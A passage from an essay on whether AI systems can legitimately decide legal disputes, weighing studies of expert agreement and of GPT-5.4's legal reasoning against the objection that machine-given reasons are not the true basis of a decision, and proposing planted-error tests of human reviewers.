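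Salinas and colleagues also argue that the professors shared a professional standard, because those who saw the same pair of answers often chose the same one. The professors agreed most on policy questions, about 77% of the time, and about 65% of the time on hypothetical cases, which most resemble lawsuits. If two professors each chose the AI answer 74% of the time without regard to its merits, they would agree 0.74² + 0.26² = 62% of the time. On this rough calculation, the evidence for a shared standard is good for policy questions and weak for hypothetical cases, though the paper's own question-by-question analysis finds more agreement than a mere preference for AI would produce.

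### When the reasons are good and the result is not

Experts' approval would be a better guide to verdicts if good reasons usually led to right results. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, using recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of each case and asked it to reason through the law and predict whether the court had found a violation. Three senior law students then graded the completeness of its reasoning in 22 cases on a scale of 1 to 5, using the court's own judgment for reference.

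The quality of the reasoning had almost no relation to whether an answer matched the court's decision. Answers that matched averaged 4.27 for completeness, and those that didn't averaged 4.20, so approving the best-reasoned answers would not have detectably helped a reader pick the ones that matched. With so few cases, the study could have missed a modest connection, and disagreeing with the court isn't always a mistake. GPT-5.4 matched the court in 77% to 82% of the cases, depending on the prompt, but the court had found a violation in 77% of them, so always answering "violation" would have done about as well.

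For example, in one case Turkish prison officials had withheld printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. The court accepted that outsiders could hide messages in large bundles of paper and that staff could not reasonably check every page. GPT-5.4 worked through the legal steps in order but missed this practical point, on which the case depended.

Raina and colleagues also had three AI models grade the same reasoning. Using AI graders would be a cheap way to run Volokh's test. The models agreed with one another more than the students did. On completeness, their Krippendorff's alpha, which like Cohen's kappa discounts agreement due to chance, was 0.41, against 0.09 for the students. But each model's marks correlated only weakly with the students' average, between 0.16 and 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the AI graders are consistent but are no substitute for people.

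Raina and colleagues explain that the students' low alpha of 0.09 is partly an artefact, of a kind that also affects kappa, because nearly all their marks were 4 or 5. The students were within one point of each other 87% of the time. The same problem makes the AI graders look worse than they are. If a single student's marks have a reliability of 0.09, the average of three students' marks has a reliability of about (3 × 0.09) ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23, and even a perfect grader's correlation with that average would be only about √0.23 = 0.48. The best AI grader's correlation of 0.33 is respectable against that ceiling. The calculation is rough, but it suggests that the students' marks were too uncertain to show how far the AI graders went wrong.

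The finding is still a reason for caution when AI systems approve one another's work. Three AI graders that favor tidy, complete analysis would all give high marks to an opinion that missed the photocopies. Salinas and colleagues got better results from an AI grader, which matched the majority of the professors about as well as the most typical professor did. Their grader chose the better of two short answers, which is probably easier than marking a long legal analysis out of five.

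### Reasons that did the deciding

Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that none of these tests could ever be sufficient, because a judgment must rest on reasons as well as reach the right result. Volokh asks only that a machine supply arguments that support its decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that people can find arguments for any decision afterwards, even one made by consulting the position of the planets. The loser is owed a decision that somebody made because of the reasons for it. This matters most in doubtful cases, where there may be no right answer until a legitimate process settles one. If part of what makes an award right is that an arbitrator weighed the arguments, the same award reached by a machine through correlation lacks that part.

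Some courts already use software to produce payment orders that a judge simply pastes into a judgment. Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts that the argument would make these invalid too, but many people would sooner give up the principle than the payment orders. Ebrahimi Afrouzi also concedes that observers can't verify the real basis of a human judge's decision, but claims we know that the reasons a machine gives are not the basis of its decision, while we can only suspect this of a judge.

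That certainty rests on the disputable assumption that a program working by correlation cannot respond to reasons. Researchers could test a program's stated reasons by changing the facts, as Posner and Saran did with the two generals. If its awards changed when the main reasons given for them no longer applied, but stayed the same when an irrelevant fact changed, Ebrahimi Afrouzi would still call the process correlation, but it would be harder to say what the losing party had missed out on.

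The objection is weaker in arbitration because American law does not require arbitrators to explain their awards unless the parties ask them to. The parties may still expect an arbitrator to have reasons.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks human review cannot provide them without making the machine redundant. A reviewer who decides the whole case afresh gives the parties a proper judgment but doesn't need the machine, while one who is tired or overworked will be tempted to approve whatever the machine has justified. Ebrahimi Afrouzi overlooks a familiar arrangement between the two. Judges sign opinions that their law clerks have drafted, and we regard the decisions as theirs if they understood the reasons and would have changed them if they had disagreed. An arbitrator can adopt a program's draft in the same way.

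The association could measure whether arbitrators really do this. It could plant a serious mistake, such as a misread deadline or an overlooked payment, in some of the drafts for old disputes, then give the drafts to reviewers along with the full file. The testers would know the right answer because they had planted the mistake. If reviewers caught nine out of ten mistakes, the association could fairly say that the award is the human arbitrator's. If they caught three, the program would be making most of the decisions, and no court would be checking them for legal error.
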